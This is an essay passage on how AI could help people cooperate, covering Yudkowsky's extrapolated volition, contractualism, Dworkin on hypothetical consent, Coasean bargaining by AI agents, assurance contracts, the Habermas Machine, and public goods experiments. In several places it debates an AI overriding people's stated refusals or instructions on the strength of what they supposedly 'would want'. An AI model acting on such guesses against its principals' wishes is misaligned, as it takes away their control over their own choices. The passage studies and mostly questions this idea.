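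A world government or strong cooperation between states could stop this kind of competition. It could also stop if defence became so much easier than attack that each community could ignore its rivals. Suppose someone thinks a world government is 20% likely, strong cooperation 30% likely without one, and such a defensive advantage 50% likely without either. The chance of having none of the three is then 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.5, or 28%. If nothing else can prevent an evolutionary future, that person must think such a future is at least 28% likely.

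Assadi doesn't claim such a future must be bad, and warns that trying to prevent it could create other dangers. A compromise that leaves every side partly dissatisfied still counts as a chosen future. So does a future in which some group decides the goals of very powerful AI systems, even though everyone else might have refused. Escaping competition therefore doesn't guarantee an outcome people would agree on.

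### What people would want if they grew up together

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, the AI theorist Yudkowsky (2004) proposed that a superintelligent AI should act on humanity's "volition", meaning what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were closer to the people they wish they were. In his example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, unaware that the diamond is in box B. Giving him box A would follow his decision but not his volition, which is for box B.

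Knowing more and thinking faster would make little difference to four selfish token players. They already know the payoffs, and thinking faster would only help them see that keeping their tokens pays more. The parts of the proposal about people developing together matter more here. Yudkowsky asks what people would want if they "had grown up farther together", so the AI should include how people would influence one another, especially the influences that make them kinder. Four players who had been neighbours for years might well put in all their tokens.

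The AI should act only where people's wishes agree, or "cohere". Agreement depends on how strong and clear each wish is, as well as how many people hold it, so a weak, confused preference held by 60% of humanity might not outweigh a strong, clear one held by 10%. Where people's wishes depend on decisions they haven't yet made, the AI should leave their options open. If too much is uncertain overall, it should stop or call a programmer.

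Yudkowsky also thinks the AI should need less agreement to prevent something than to steer people towards a particular result. If people's distant future selves placed an enormous value on cheesecake, for reasons nobody today could understand, the AI shouldn't fill everyone's life with cheesecake, but it might reasonably stop people from destroying existing cheesecakes. In a fishery, an AI would need less agreement to stop the fleet from catching the last breeding cod than to set a quota for every boat. This seems right, since an AI that wrongly forbids one thing still leaves people most of their choices.

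Among friends, Yudkowsky advises much more caution. If Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, "that settles it", because humans are bad at guessing what others would want and too ready to interfere for their own good. But he says different precautions apply to a powerful AI. He doesn't think a genie helps Fred by warning him that a wish is deadly and then granting it anyway.

So the friend's right to refuse is not a firm limit on the AI. Yudkowsky relies on the AI being far better than a friend at working out what people want, and he describes the central step of that calculation only as "something complicated". People could check a guess about which box holds the diamond by opening it, but it would be much harder to check a guess about what humanity would want after growing up together for longer.

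### A cheaper way to estimate an agreement

A more practical proposal comes from Levine, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment*. Contractualism is the view that people with different values should live by terms they would all accept under fair conditions. Ideally, everyone affected by a decision would negotiate with full information and unlimited time. A self-driving car at a busy junction can't hold a meeting, so the AI would use cheaper methods when it has to. On the street where the homes share one electricity cable, these might be:

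| Method | What the AI does about the evening overload |
| --- | --- |
| Actual bargaining | Asks the households to negotiate |
| Simulated bargaining | Estimates what each household needs and works out what they would settle on |
| Universalisation | Considers what would happen if every home ran its heating at full power |
| Stored rule | Applies a rule that worked before, such as turning every home down by a fifth |

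Each method can go wrong. A stored rule would leave the newborn baby cold, and so would simulated bargaining if the AI didn't know about the baby. Universalisation fails when the best result doesn't require everyone to do the same thing. Schelling imagined health officials announcing that a vaccine has risks of its own, so it would be best to vaccinate only two-thirds of the population. Vaccinating everyone would be better than vaccinating no one, but worse than vaccinating two-thirds.

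Levine and colleagues suggest comparing possible agreements by multiplying together each person's gain over what they would get without a deal. The mathematician John Nash had proposed this as a solution to bargaining problems. In the token game, everyone starts from 20. If all four give, each gains 12, and the product is 12⁴, or 20,736. If three give and the fourth keeps everything, the gains are 4, 4, 4 and 24, and the product is 1,536. The product is zero if any player gains nothing, so this method favours deals that benefit everyone.

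The calculation should compare only deals that leave each party better off than their best alternative, which is how Levine and colleagues define a contract. Without this condition, a deal can score well even though some players lose. If two players give and two keep, the givers each lose 4 and the keepers each gain 16. Multiplying the two losses gives a positive number, so the product for all four players is 4,096, higher than when three players give and all four gain. People could still dispute whether the highest product is the right way to choose among the deals that meet the condition.

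An AI should spend more effort on finding out what people want when a mistake would be serious than when it would be trivial. As one of several ways to make this idea precise, Levine and colleagues propose that the AI pick the method with the highest expected product of the players' gains after subtracting the cost of using it, including the cost of asking people what they want. The result depends on the units, because measuring the gains in half-tokens would multiply the product by 16 but only double the cost. Four people who can answer a message in a minute can bargain with little effort, so the AI should usually ask them.

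### Would they have consented?

In *The Original Position* (1973), the legal philosopher Dworkin raised an objection that applies to all these proposals. John Rawls had defended principles of justice as the ones people would choose if they didn't know their own talents. Dworkin replied that a hypothetical contract is "no contract at all".

Suppose some poker players discover in the middle of a hand that the deck is a card short. The player who is about to win never agreed to cancel the hand in this situation, so the others can't hold them to it, even if they would have agreed beforehand. The others can only argue that cancelling is fair, and what the player would have said adds nothing to that argument. Similarly, suppose the owner of a painting didn't know its value on Monday and would have sold it for $100. If they find out on Tuesday that it is valuable, no court should force them to sell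 it for $100 on Wednesday.

Dworkin allows that hypothetical consent sometimes matters. A doctor who finds a man unconscious and bleeding may give him a transfusion if there is every reason to think he would agree. The patient loses nothing by not being asked, because he would have said yes at the time.

Defenders of the agreed outcome can accept all this and treat the imagined agreement as evidence of people's interests rather than as consent. On this view, imagining an agreement is a way to find out whether a proposal is good for everyone, and the agreement's authority comes from the reasons that would lead people to sign. Rawls gave a related answer, which Dworkin quotes, that the conditions of his imagined agreement are ones people already accept or could come to accept on reflection.

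The evidence is fairly good in the token game. Unlike the painting's owner, the players already know what they stand to gain. Their instructions to keep the tokens don't count strongly against a deal, because nobody has asked them what they want done with all 80. But unlike the doctor's patient, they are awake, so the AI can ask them. It therefore has good reason to suggest the deal and much less reason to move their tokens without asking.

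If the AI can't reach people in time, it may have to act on evidence of what they would agree to. Suppose a river is about to flood four houses at night, and an AI can save them by opening gates that let the water into all four gardens. The owners are asleep, so the AI can't ask them. Opening the gates seems as reasonable as giving the transfusion, provided the water doesn't flood a fifth person's house.

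This reply to Dworkin has drawbacks. If the imagined agreement isn't consent, the AI can't claim that the players authorized what it does, and Nozick's objection to giving people benefits they never asked for still stands. The AI also has to be right about the players' interests, and Hayek gave good reasons to doubt that it would be.

Mill also thought that people who expect a government to handle all their joint concerns have "their faculties only half developed", and that managing these concerns themselves teaches them public spirit. An AI that guessed every agreement correctly would still deprive people of that practice.

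## The case for helping people reach agreements themselves

Mill wanted people to practice managing their joint concerns, and an AI could let them do so by helping them reach their own agreements. In the token game, it would move the tokens only on terms that all four players had accepted. Supporters of this approach think people often fail to cooperate because reaching an agreement takes a lot of time and resources, and that AI can greatly reduce both.

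### Cattle and crops

In *The Problem of Social Cost* (1960), the economist Ronald Coase imagined a cattle-raiser whose steers stray onto a neighbouring farmer's field. Two steers destroy crops worth $3 a year and three destroy $6, so the third steer costs the farmer $3. Suppose the third steer would earn the cattle-raiser $2. If the law makes the cattle-raiser pay for the damage, that steer isn't worth keeping. If the law doesn't, the farmer can offer $2.50 to keep the herd at two, and both gain. If the third steer would earn $4, it stays under either law, because the farmer won't pay more than $3 to be rid of it. In both cases, the law affects who pays whom but not the size of the herd.

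According to the Coase theorem, as Medema (2020) states it, if people are rational and making deals costs nothing, they will use resources efficiently regardless of who holds the rights at the start.

Coase knew that people making a deal have to find out whom to deal with, tell them the terms, negotiate, write a contract and check that everyone keeps to it. Economists call these burdens transaction costs, and they grow quickly with the number of people involved. Hume's two neighbours need one conversation about their meadow, but a thousand neighbours make up 499,500 pairs. Coase thought economists overrated regulation, but he accepted that it might do better than bargaining when smoke affects a large number of people.

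### An agent for everyone

Seb Krier, in *Coasean Bargaining at Scale*, argues that AI could remove most of these costs. Krier works on AI policy at Google DeepMind but wrote the essay in a personal capacity. He imagines that everyone has an AI agent that knows what they want and bargains for them. When a delivery lorry's agent plans a route past the home of a child with asthma, the family's agent asks for a fee. The lorry's agent pays it or reroutes the lorry, whichever is cheaper. If a neighbour in labour has to get to hospital, all the agents on the street drop their fees at once. If a factory's owners want to emit more smoke, the agents of 10,000 residents can form a coalition and name a single price.

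This partly answers Hayek, since the family doesn't have to explain the asthma to a planner. Krier still wants a state to run courts, define rights and forbid some things outright, so that nobody can buy permission to release a dangerous virus, for example.

AI agents can already handle simple deals. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a week in which Claude models bought and sold belongings for 69 of the company's employees. Claude interviewed each person for less than ten minutes, and each agent had $100 to spend. The agents negotiated without consulting anyone and closed 186 deals worth just over $4,000. People generally rated the deals as fair, although one man's agent bought him a snowboard identical to the one he already owned. Protecting a fishery is much harder than selling a snowboard, because people who don't help protect the fishery can still benefit from it.

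The snowboard example also shows that an agent's signature isn't quite the same as its user's agreement. An agent that signs without asking is guessing what its user would accept, much like an AI that acts on an imagined agreement. The user at least chose to have an agent, and can tell it to check before it signs. But people whose agents make thousands of small deals in the background won't get much of the practice that Mill wanted for them.

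Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025) are more cautious in *The Coasean Singularity?* They agree that agents will make it easier to search, communicate and write contracts, but they also expect new problems, including congestion and prices that are deliberately hard to compare. When sending an offer takes no effort, everybody sends one, as public offices are finding with AI-written comments. They think evidence is needed to determine whether people end up better off overall.

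### A pledge that pays either way

A better contract can sometimes help people reach an agreement when more bargaining can't. Suppose a flood barrier costs 200 and ten residents each value it at 30. Together they value it at 300, so it is worth building, but each would prefer the others to pay.

Tabarrok (1998), in *The private provision of public goods via dominant assurance contracts*, separates two reasons for not paying. A resident may fear wasting money on a barrier that never gets built, or may hope to free ride on one that does. An ordinary assurance contract deals with both by collecting the money only if all ten residents pledge. Nobody loses money on a failed project, and nobody can free ride, because the project needs every resident's pledge. But a resident who expects someone else to refuse still has no reason to pledge. That expectation is self-fulfilling if everyone shares it,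 because then nobody pledges.

Tabarrok's solution is to pay people for pledging if the project fails. An organiser asks each resident to pledge 22, builds the barrier only if all ten do, and otherwise pays 5 to everyone who pledged. One resident's gain is then:

| How many of the other nine pledge | Gain from pledging | Gain from refusing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All nine | 30 − 22 = 8 | 0 |
| Eight or fewer | 5 | 0 |

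Pledging is now a dominant strategy. All ten pledge, so the organiser collects 220, spends 200, keeps 20, and never has to pay the 5. But the residents have to believe the organiser would pay it. An AI could help by holding the organiser's money as well as the pledges.

Suppose one resident lives on a hill and values the barrier at only 10. The other nine still do best by pledging, but the resident on the hill would lose 12 by joining them, and so refuses. The barrier doesn't get built, although the ten together value it at 280, and the organiser owes the other nine a total of 45. An organiser who knew about the hill could ask only the other nine for 23 each and build if all of them pledged, but then everyone would have a reason to claim to live on a hill. If the organiser instead accepts any nine pledges out of ten, a resident who expects the other nine to pledge does better to refuse, which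 puts the residents in a game of Chicken over who gets the barrier without paying.

The contract works badly when the organiser has to guess how much residents value the barrier. Suppose each resident has a 90% chance of valuing it at 30 and a 10% chance of valuing it at 10, and only the resident knows which. Pledging isn't worthwhile for someone who values it at 10, so the contract succeeds only if all ten value it at 30, which has a probability of 0.9¹⁰, or 35%. The organiser gains 20 if it succeeds and pays out about 42 on average if it fails, for an expected loss of about 21. A sensible organiser wouldn't offer this contract, even though the barrier is almost certainly worth building.

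Tabarrok lets the organiser choose the price, the bonus and the number of pledges required, but funding projects for large groups remains difficult. If people's valuations are spread evenly between zero and some maximum, his formula implies that the best contract for 100 people raises, on average and after paying bonuses, about 4% of what the project is worth to them. For 10,000 people, it raises about 0.4%. *Scaling laws for dominant assurance contracts* also says that revenue grows only with the square root of the number of people, and suggests that advanced AI might do better by predicting what each person would pay. Cato Unbound's *Making Markets Work Better* (2017) reports that Timothy Cason and Robertas Zubrickas found in experiments that such contracts led groups to provide more public goods.

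### Quadratic funding

A barrier is either high enough or it isn't, but a group can spend any amount on a park or on free software. For projects like these, Vitalik Buterin, Zoë Hitzig and Glen Weyl proposed quadratic funding in 2018. People give what they like, and a central pool tops up their gifts so that the project receives

(√c₁ + √c₂ + … + √cₙ)²,

where cᵢ is the gift from person i. If one person gives 10, the project gets 10. If ten people give 1 each, it gets 100, of which the pool supplies 90. Broad support therefore counts for more than one large donor.

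The formula also makes giving worthwhile. In the token game, suppose three players have each put in 1 token and the pool has topped up the total to 9. If a fourth player puts in 1, the total rises to 16. That player gives 1 token and gets back 2.8 from the 7 extra tokens.

Somebody has to fund the pool, perhaps through taxes, and the formula is easy to cheat. One person who splits 10 equally among ten fake accounts gets 90 from the pool for their own project. Ten real people can do the same by agreeing to support a project that benefits only them, and agents that make agreements easier to reach would make this collusion easier too.

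### The Habermas Machine

People also need terms they can all accept. In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024), Tessler, Bakker and colleagues tested an AI mediator called the Habermas Machine in experiments with 5,734 people in Britain. They named it after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who thought that people who reason together under ideal conditions will come to agree.

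People in groups of about five each privately wrote a short opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One language model drafted many group statements, and a second predicted how each member would rank them. The system ran a simulated election with these predictions and showed the group the leading statements. Members then ranked these statements themselves and criticised the winner, and the system produced revised versions for another vote.

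In 75 of the groups, members preferred the machine's statement 56% of the time over one from a human mediator, a participant who had some training and was promised a bonus for winning. The margin was modest and the mediators were amateurs, but the machine took seconds rather than minutes. In other groups, members preferred the revised statement to the first one about two-thirds of the time. Minority opinions, which made up 29% of the total, had a weight of 29% in the first statements and 36% in those revised after criticism.

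People's own views also moved closer together. The gap between the larger and smaller sides of a group grew by about 8 percentage points on average, and in one set of groups the share that were unanimous rose from 23% to 39%. Groups whose members only read each other's opinions showed no such change. The results were similar in an online citizens' assembly of 200 people chosen to represent the British population, where support for reducing the number of people in prison rose from 60% to 75%, though opinions on Brexit didn't change. The convergence may be due more to mediation than to AI, because views also converged when the human mediator had written the better statement.

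However, endorsing a statement doesn't commit anyone to act on it. The four players in the token game could all endorse "everyone should put in 20 tokens" and then keep theirs. The Habermas Machine is therefore better suited to assurance games, where people need to know what the others think, than to prisoner's dilemmas.

Governments are starting to try similar tools. The Stanford Daily's *HAI's Digital Economy Lab launches deliberation platform in DC* describes a public meeting in Washington, D.C., that used a Stanford-built platform to discuss the government's use of AI. According to the city's technology office, the main conclusion was that citizens want AI to help them deal with the government, which commits no one to much. Weinberg (2026) thinks AI could let tens of thousands of people deliberate together, but also that democratic institutions aren't yet able to govern the process. *Can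 AI mediation improve democratic deliberation* warns that the model predicting people's rankings may be less accurate for those who don't write in standard English. They can object to the result in a small group, but may find it harder to get it corrected if AI ever mediates for a whole city.

### Rival AI developers

The companies building AI may need an agreement of their own. They might agree, for example, to limit how capable their models may become, and to let a company pass the limit only after showing that it has adequate safeguards. The boards in Critch's story wanted this kind of agreement and couldn't get it.

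A limit needs a measure, and one candidate is perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of 8 means that the model's uncertainty about the next word is, on average, the same as in a choice among eight equally likely words. Lower scores are better, so the agreement would set a minimum score.

But perplexity misses much of what makes models capable, and a limit on it would probably push companies towards reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for succeeding at tasks. This training can make a model much more capable without making it better at predicting ordinary text, so a company could stay within the limit and keep racing. Similarly, when regulators limited the length of fishing boats, owners built wider ones.

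The villagers of Törbel could limit their cows because anyone could count them. AI developers don't yet have anything as easy to count, and better negotiators won't change that. Developers would also need someone to do the counting, and a penalty large enough to matter to a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars. Competition authorities might object too, since rivals who agree to hold back their products can look a lot like the two bakers.

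### When breaking the deal pays

*The AI Layoff Trap (2026)* argues that making bargaining easier wouldn't solve this kind of problem. In its model, a firm that replaces workers with AI saves on wages, but the workers then spend less, and much of that loss falls on other firms. Automating is each firm's dominant strategy, and they automate more than is good for them all. Giving every worker a bargaining agent doesn't help, because a firm's deal with its own workers leaves out the harm to other firms. Even if firms could bargain freely with each other, each would gain by breaking the deal. The paper concludes that the obstacle is "incentive compatibility, not transaction costs", meaning that a deal lasts only if each party is better off keeping it.

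Coase would have counted checking on people as a transaction cost, so this disagreement is partly about words. But it matters which transaction costs AI reduces, because making it easier to talk does little for the token players unless someone also holds their tokens.

To address the enforcement problem, Krier would have agents put money in escrow and track reputations, backed by courts. In the fishery with four users, someone who breaks the limit of 10 boat-days can earn 625 in a season instead of 400. If an AI held a deposit of 250 from each user and always caught cheats, breaking the limit would leave a user worse off. If it caught only half of them, the deposit would have to be more than 450, which is more than an honest user earns. A deposit also binds only those who pay it, so it wouldn't have kept the newcomers out of Mawelle.

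Researchers have begun to study how AI agents use such commitments. *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts (2026)* introduces a test in which self-interested agents negotiate their own contracts, some in ordinary language and some in formal terms. Krier admits that contracts with governments are harder to secure, because a government can break its word and there is no higher authority to object. He hopes that public records and automated audits would make breaking a contract more embarrassing for a government.

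### Hold-outs

When a deal needs everyone's consent, one person can demand most of the gain. Suppose a developer would make 150 from an ugly building, and ten neighbours would each accept 10 to put up with it. If nine of them ask for 10, the tenth can ask for almost 60. If two of them ask for that much, the total exceeds 150 and the deal fails.

Krier suggests that the neighbours form a bargaining club. Each privately tells the software the least they would accept, and the software makes the developer one offer for the whole group. Everyone receives the same price, so Krier argues that exaggerating can only make the deal fail. That is true if the price doesn't depend on what the neighbours say. If the developer has offered 15 each, a neighbour who falsely claims to need 20 loses the 15. But if the software sets the price at the highest figure anyone names, a neighbour who says 14 instead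 of 10 gets 14, and so does everyone else.

A fixed price can block a deal that would benefit everyone. If one neighbour really needs 25, an offer of 15 each fails, even though the ten neighbours would accept 115 in total and the developer would make 150. This is the same problem as with the house on the hill, and easier communication doesn't remove it, because people can still gain by hiding what they want.

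For stubborn cases, Krier would tax people on the price they claim, or make those who block a project compensate everyone who would have gained from it. At a tax of 5% a year, claiming to need 60 would cost 3 a year. The tax would discourage bluffing, but it would also charge a neighbour who really can't bear the building. Somebody would also need the power to collect it, and a hold-out who never agreed to the tax might reasonably object that this is no longer bargaining.

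### Rich and poor, strong and weak

Suppose the family of the child with asthma can afford only 2 a day for clean air, and a detour would cost the lorry's operator 5. If the operator has the right to use the street, the lorry keeps coming. If the family has the right to clean air and wouldn't sell it for less than 50, the lorry takes the detour. Both results count as efficient. Medema notes that people use resources the same way whoever holds the rights only if further conditions hold, including that wealth doesn't limit how people express what they value.

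Krier accepts this and calls the starting allocation of rights "a constitutional choice". He would begin with the rights that existing law gives people and let democratic politics change them. Everyone would have an equal vote on some community matters, and the state would pay for basic agents for the poor, as it pays for public defenders. These are sensible answers, but they mean that politics decides the family's position before any agent makes an offer.

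Some people may also have more capable agents than others. Anthropic secretly ran extra versions of its market in which some people had Claude Opus 4.5 and others had the smaller Haiku 4.5. For the same item, a seller with Opus got $2.68 more on average, and a buyer with Opus paid $2.45 less, in a market where the median price was $12. Opus sold a broken folding bike for $65, and Haiku sold the same bike to the same buyer for $38. Telling an agent to bargain hard made no clear difference.

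Krier expects people to spot bad agents quickly and abandon them, but Anthropic's participants didn't. On a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, deals by Opus scored 4.05 and deals by Haiku 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in another, 11 preferred their results with Haiku. The participants were a small group of volunteers from one company, but they know more about AI models than most people. Krier also points out that a billionaire's phone is no better than anyone else's. The same may become true of agents, though for now developers charge more for their stronger models.

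### Who owns the marketplace

A company that runs both sides' agents could steer them towards deals that earn it a commission, and a company that runs a mediator decides which compromises people see. Tessler and colleagues found no evidence that slanted statements had changed people's opinions, but they had built their system to be fair. Shahidi and colleagues expect a lot to depend on whether agents work inside one company's platform or can move between several.

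Krier relies on competition here. Users who dislike a provider can leave, and he thinks AI services are much less likely than social networks to trap people who stay because everyone else does. That may be true of an assistant that helps one person write letters, but a place to bargain is useful only if the other parties are there too. Ten thousand residents might all prefer a fairer marketplace, but none of them gains by moving to an empty one. They would be in a stag hunt, and the obvious place to organise the move would be the marketplace they wanted to leave.

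## What public goods experiments show about why cooperation fails

An AI has more reason to follow someone's choice if that person understood it. When economists have real people play the token game for money, most give something at first and then less as the rounds go by. The usual account instead assumes that all four players understand that keeping their tokens pays more, and so keep them. The real players may be willing to give only while others do, may misunderstand the game, or may get tired of making the effort. The explanation matters to an AI that holds their tokens, because a choice to keep everything means something different in each case.

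### Ten rounds and a surprise restart

*Why Free Ride?* (Andreoni, 1988) reports an experiment that researchers still argue about. Seventy students at the University of Michigan played ten rounds in groups of five. Each round, every student had 50 tokens, each worth one cent to the student if kept or half a cent to every member of the group if given. Keeping them all was the dominant strategy. Some students, called Partners, stayed in the same group throughout. A computer reshuffled the others, called Strangers, after every round. Students could not talk to each other or see what any one person had given.

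| Average tokens given, out of 50 | Round 1 | Round 5 | Round 10 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Partners | 24.1 | 18.4 | 5.8 |
| Strangers | 25.4 | 23.1 | 12.2 |

In the first round, 17% of the Partners gave nothing. In the last, 70% did.

Andreoni tested two explanations for this decline. Players might need a few rounds to learn that they earn more by keeping their money. Or they might be selfish and strategic, giving early on to encourage the others and stopping as the end approaches. That strategy is useless to Strangers, who will be in a different group next round. If players were strategic, Partners should therefore have given more than Strangers, but Partners gave less in all ten rounds.

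To test whether students gave less over time because they had learned that giving loses them money, Andreoni surprised half of them after round ten by announcing another ten rounds. If they had learned this, their giving should have stayed low. But the Partners immediately returned to giving almost exactly what they had given in round 1. The Strangers' giving rose from 9.9 tokens to 14.5, then fell to 5.3 two rounds later. Andreoni stopped the game after three of the promised ten rounds because there wasn't enough money to pay the students for more.

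Only 15 Partners, in three groups, went through this restart. Croson (1996), in *Partners and strangers revisited*, repeated the experiment and found results that fit strategic play after all, but not simple learning. Andreoni and Croson later noted that their two experiments got different results on whether Partners or Strangers give more, but that the restart had a bigger effect on Partners in both. The rebound is therefore the more dependable result. It counts against simple learning more than against strategic play, because a strategic player has a reason to give again when new rounds begin.

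If the players are strategic, they understand the game well, and an AI can take their instructions at face value. They keep their tokens in round ten because they expect the others to keep theirs, or because they don't care what the others do. They would still sign a binding deal to contribute, as the selfish players in the textbook version would.

### What makes people give more

One statistical review pooled 27 studies of this kind of game, with 711 groups in total. People gave more when each token returned more to every member, when they could talk, when the group stayed the same, and when the instructions described giving in a positive way. Children gave more than adults. People gave less if they started with unequal amounts, if they had played before, or if the experimenters first asked them to guess what others would do.

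A selfish player who plays once and understands the payoffs would ignore most of this. Raising the return on a token from 0.4 to 0.7 lowers the cost of giving it from 0.6 to 0.3, but the player still earns more by keeping it. People who give more when the return rises may care about the others, who now get more from each gift. Or they may be making a mistake that now loses them less money and so takes longer to notice.

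Decisions that people make only once can help separate explanations for why they contribute, because people haven't yet had a chance to notice a mistake. In *Increasing benefits in one-time public goods does not promote cooperation*, Struwe, Blanco and Walker (2024) found that a higher return didn't raise contributions in such decisions. This counts against the idea that people weigh how much good their contributions will do. They may give because it seems decent, and consider the return only later.

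### Giving as long as others give

Conditional cooperation can explain both the generous start and the decline, even if no one learns anything about the payoffs. In *Are people conditionally cooperative?*, Fischbacher, Gächter and Fehr (2001) measured it directly with 44 students in Zurich, who played the token game with the usual numbers.

Each student first chose an ordinary contribution. Then they filled in a table showing how much they would give for each whole-number average contribution by the other three, from 0 to 20. In each group, a die roll picked one player whose table would count, while the other three made their ordinary contributions. Any entry in the table could therefore cost the student real money. The students knew they would play only once, so they couldn't gain by building a reputation.

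| Type | Share of students | What they chose |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Conditional cooperators | 50% | Give more when the others give more |
| Free riders | 30% | Give nothing, whatever the others do |
| Hump-shaped | 14% | Roughly match the others up to 10 tokens, then give less as the others give more |
| Other | 7% | No clear link to what the others give |

Only four of the 22 conditional cooperators always matched the others exactly. Most of the rest gave slightly less, which matters when the game is repeated. Suppose every conditional cooperator gives 10 tokens in the first round. In each later round, each one gives either the average of what the other three gave in the round before or 80% of that average.

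| What each conditional cooperator gives | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Four who match exactly | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Four who give 80% | 10 | 8 | 6.4 | 5.1 | 4.1 |
| Three who match exactly, with one free rider | 10 | 6.7 | 4.4 | 3.0 | 2.0 |
| Three who give 80%, with one free rider | 10 | 5.3 | 2.8 | 1.5 | 0.8 |

Contributions fall in every group except the one where all four players match the others' contributions exactly. This happens without anyone becoming more selfish, since each player follows the same rule in round 5 as in round 1. Fischbacher and colleagues expected contributions to fall in almost any group of anonymous players, although half of the students in their experiment were conditional cooperators.

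On this explanation, someone who keeps nearly all their tokens in round 5 is refusing to let the others take advantage of them, which doesn't mean they want everyone to keep their tokens. An AI that looked only at their latest choice would mistake a response to the other players for a settled preference.

The filled-in table would be a much better instruction than a single number, but an AI that only carried out four such tables might still not get the group to cooperate. If all four players exactly match what the others give, any equal contribution from 0 to 20 fits all their tables, so the AI could choose 20 without going against anyone's wishes. If all four give 80% of what the others give, only zero fits, and the AI would have to ask whether they would each give a little more as part of a deal.

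### Cooperating with a computer

All this assumes that players who match the others are trying to be fair. Burton-Chellew, El Mouden and West (2016), in *Conditional cooperation and confusion in public-goods experiments*, had people play with computers, which gain nothing from kindness. The players divided into the same types as before. Those who misunderstood how to earn the most tended to cooperate more. The usual test questions didn't guarantee that players understood the game.

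*The Strategy Method Risks Conflating Confusion with a Social Preference* (Burton-Chellew, D'Amico and Guérin, 2022) reports the larger follow-up. In Lausanne, 845 people filled in the contribution table twice, once for a group of people and once for a group of computers. The instructions said that each computer would give a random number of tokens and that only the player's own earnings were at stake. Before starting, players had to click a button to confirm they understood that they were in a group with only the computer.

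| | With people | With computers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Conditional cooperators | 76% | 69% |
| Free riders | 10% | 17% |
| Average contribution, out of 20 | 6.8 | 6.0 |

A fair-minded player who understood the game would match other people's contributions but contribute nothing when playing with computers. Only 7% did that, while 65% were conditional cooperators with both people and computers. Even among 64 players whose tables for the computer game were pre-filled with zeros, 70% changed them.

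Many players seem to mistake the token game for something like a stag hunt, in which the best choice depends on what the others do. Players who believe this copy the others to earn more, but lose money. If so, contributions would decline because players gradually discover their mistake. To test this, Burton-Chellew and Guérin (2022), in *Self-interested learning is more important than fair-minded conditional cooperation*, separated two kinds of information that players normally get together. Seeing their own payoffs did more to make people stop giving than seeing what others had given. Burton-Chellew and West, in *Payoff-based learning best explains the rate of decline in cooperation*, also compared 237 published games and found that contributions fell faster where it was easier to learn that giving doesn't pay.

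The rebound after a restart was a problem for Andreoni's version of learning, but it seems to be less of a problem for this explanation, because people also give more after a restart when they know that their partners are computers. Renewed trust in other people therefore can't be the only cause of the rebound.

An obvious way to test whether contributions decline because players learn the incentives is to explain the incentives beforehand. In Munich, researchers gave 45 of 93 students an extra paragraph explaining that keeping everything would earn them the most whatever the others did, that the group would earn the most if everyone gave everything, and that people who give more than their partners end up with less. Two-thirds of these students were still conditional cooperators, compared with 60% of those who got the standard instructions. Over ten rounds they gave 7.5 tokens on average,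 and the others gave 9.1. That difference could easily be due to chance, though the experiment was so small that it could have missed a real drop of about two tokens. Contributions also declined at about the same rate in both groups, which is odd if the decline comes from learning incentives that about half the players had already read about.

Conditional cooperators also seem to notice what giving achieves. In another experiment, which varied the payoffs, they matched other people's contributions only if doing so made the group better off. Someone simply copying the others would have matched them even when it didn't help the group.

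Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Confusion cannot explain cooperative behavior in public goods games*, gave players more training and then compared how they played with people and with computers. This time the mix of player types differed between the two games, and players contributed significantly more when playing with people. They also contributed when playing with computers, and Wang and colleagues suggest they may have been following a social norm.

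Two replies disputed how well the training had worked. Strømland, Koppel and colleagues (2024), in *Confusion remains an important issue in public goods game experiments*, point to a question that Burton-Chellew's team had used. It asks whether the amount a player should give to earn as much as possible in one round depends on what the others give. The correct answer is no, but 74% of the trained players in one of Wang's experiments got it wrong. Fosgaard and Wengström (2024), in *Insufficient evidence to conclude that confusion cannot explain cooperative behavior*, object that no group in the study received ordinary instructions, so nobody can tell what the extra training changed. Wang and colleagues answered that experimenters should try to minimise confusion and shouldn't use it to explain cooperation.

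Both sides have good evidence for part of what they claim. Many players are confused, and a contribution table alone can't show that someone cares about fairness. But confusion doesn't seem to explain all of the giving. *Confusion and Learning in the Voluntary Contributions Game*, a 2012 paper from the University of Nottingham, compared the normal game with one in which players had much less information, and concluded that simple learning couldn't produce the usual pattern of contributions. It also questioned the common claim that confused players make people look more cooperative than they are. Habit could also explain some of the gifts to computers, because people who share fairly all day may keep doing it in a laboratory where it makes no sense. Burton-Chellew and colleagues accept this possibility but point out that such habits would also make choices in these games a poor guide to what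 people want.

Some players may cooperate because they misunderstand the game, although we usually worry that misunderstanding prevents cooperation. An AI that showed each player the table of incomes might persuade some of them to stop giving, which would leave the group poorer. It shouldn't keep them confused for their own good, since they would be giving away money because of a mistake. It could instead explain the whole dilemma, including what everyone would gain from a binding deal. Fosgaard and Wengström report that some players don't realise that the group does best when everyone gives. If these players tell the AI to keep all their money, that is almost no evidence of whether they would accept such a deal.

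### Tired of paying in Sierra Leone

Laboratory games last an hour or so and involve small sums. Sabin, Klinowski and Reed-Tsochas (2026), in *Punctuated decline of human cooperation*, followed 1,589 groups of borrowers in Sierra Leone, with 7,108 members, for up to five years. Groups typically had five members, and many of the borrowers were market traders or ran other very small businesses. Each group shared a loan equally and repaid it together every month. If the group didn't repay in full, every member lost the chance of another loan.

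This differs from the token game because a group that falls slightly short gets none of the shared benefit. Each member has a reason to pay if the payment will save the group's credit, but would prefer to pay less than a full share and let the others make up the difference. In interviews, 91% of the groups reported that at least one member had done this at some point.

Payments started high and fell over the course of each loan. Among groups that repaid a loan and got another, the share of the scheduled payment that arrived within 30 days fell by an average of 0.6 percentage points a month, rose by 4.2 points when the new loan began, then fell again. The decline got faster with each new loan, even in the 197 groups that lasted for at least five loans, so the weakest groups weren't the only ones whose payments fell.

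Learning can't easily explain why people would start paying again with the same partners under the same rules, or why groups failed after years of success. Strategy doesn't explain these patterns well either, because there was no fixed last loan and so borrowers had no final round to plan for. A borrower who intended to cheat would do best to take the loan and repay nothing, since someone who pays for eight months and then lets the group default has lost those payments and still loses access to credit.

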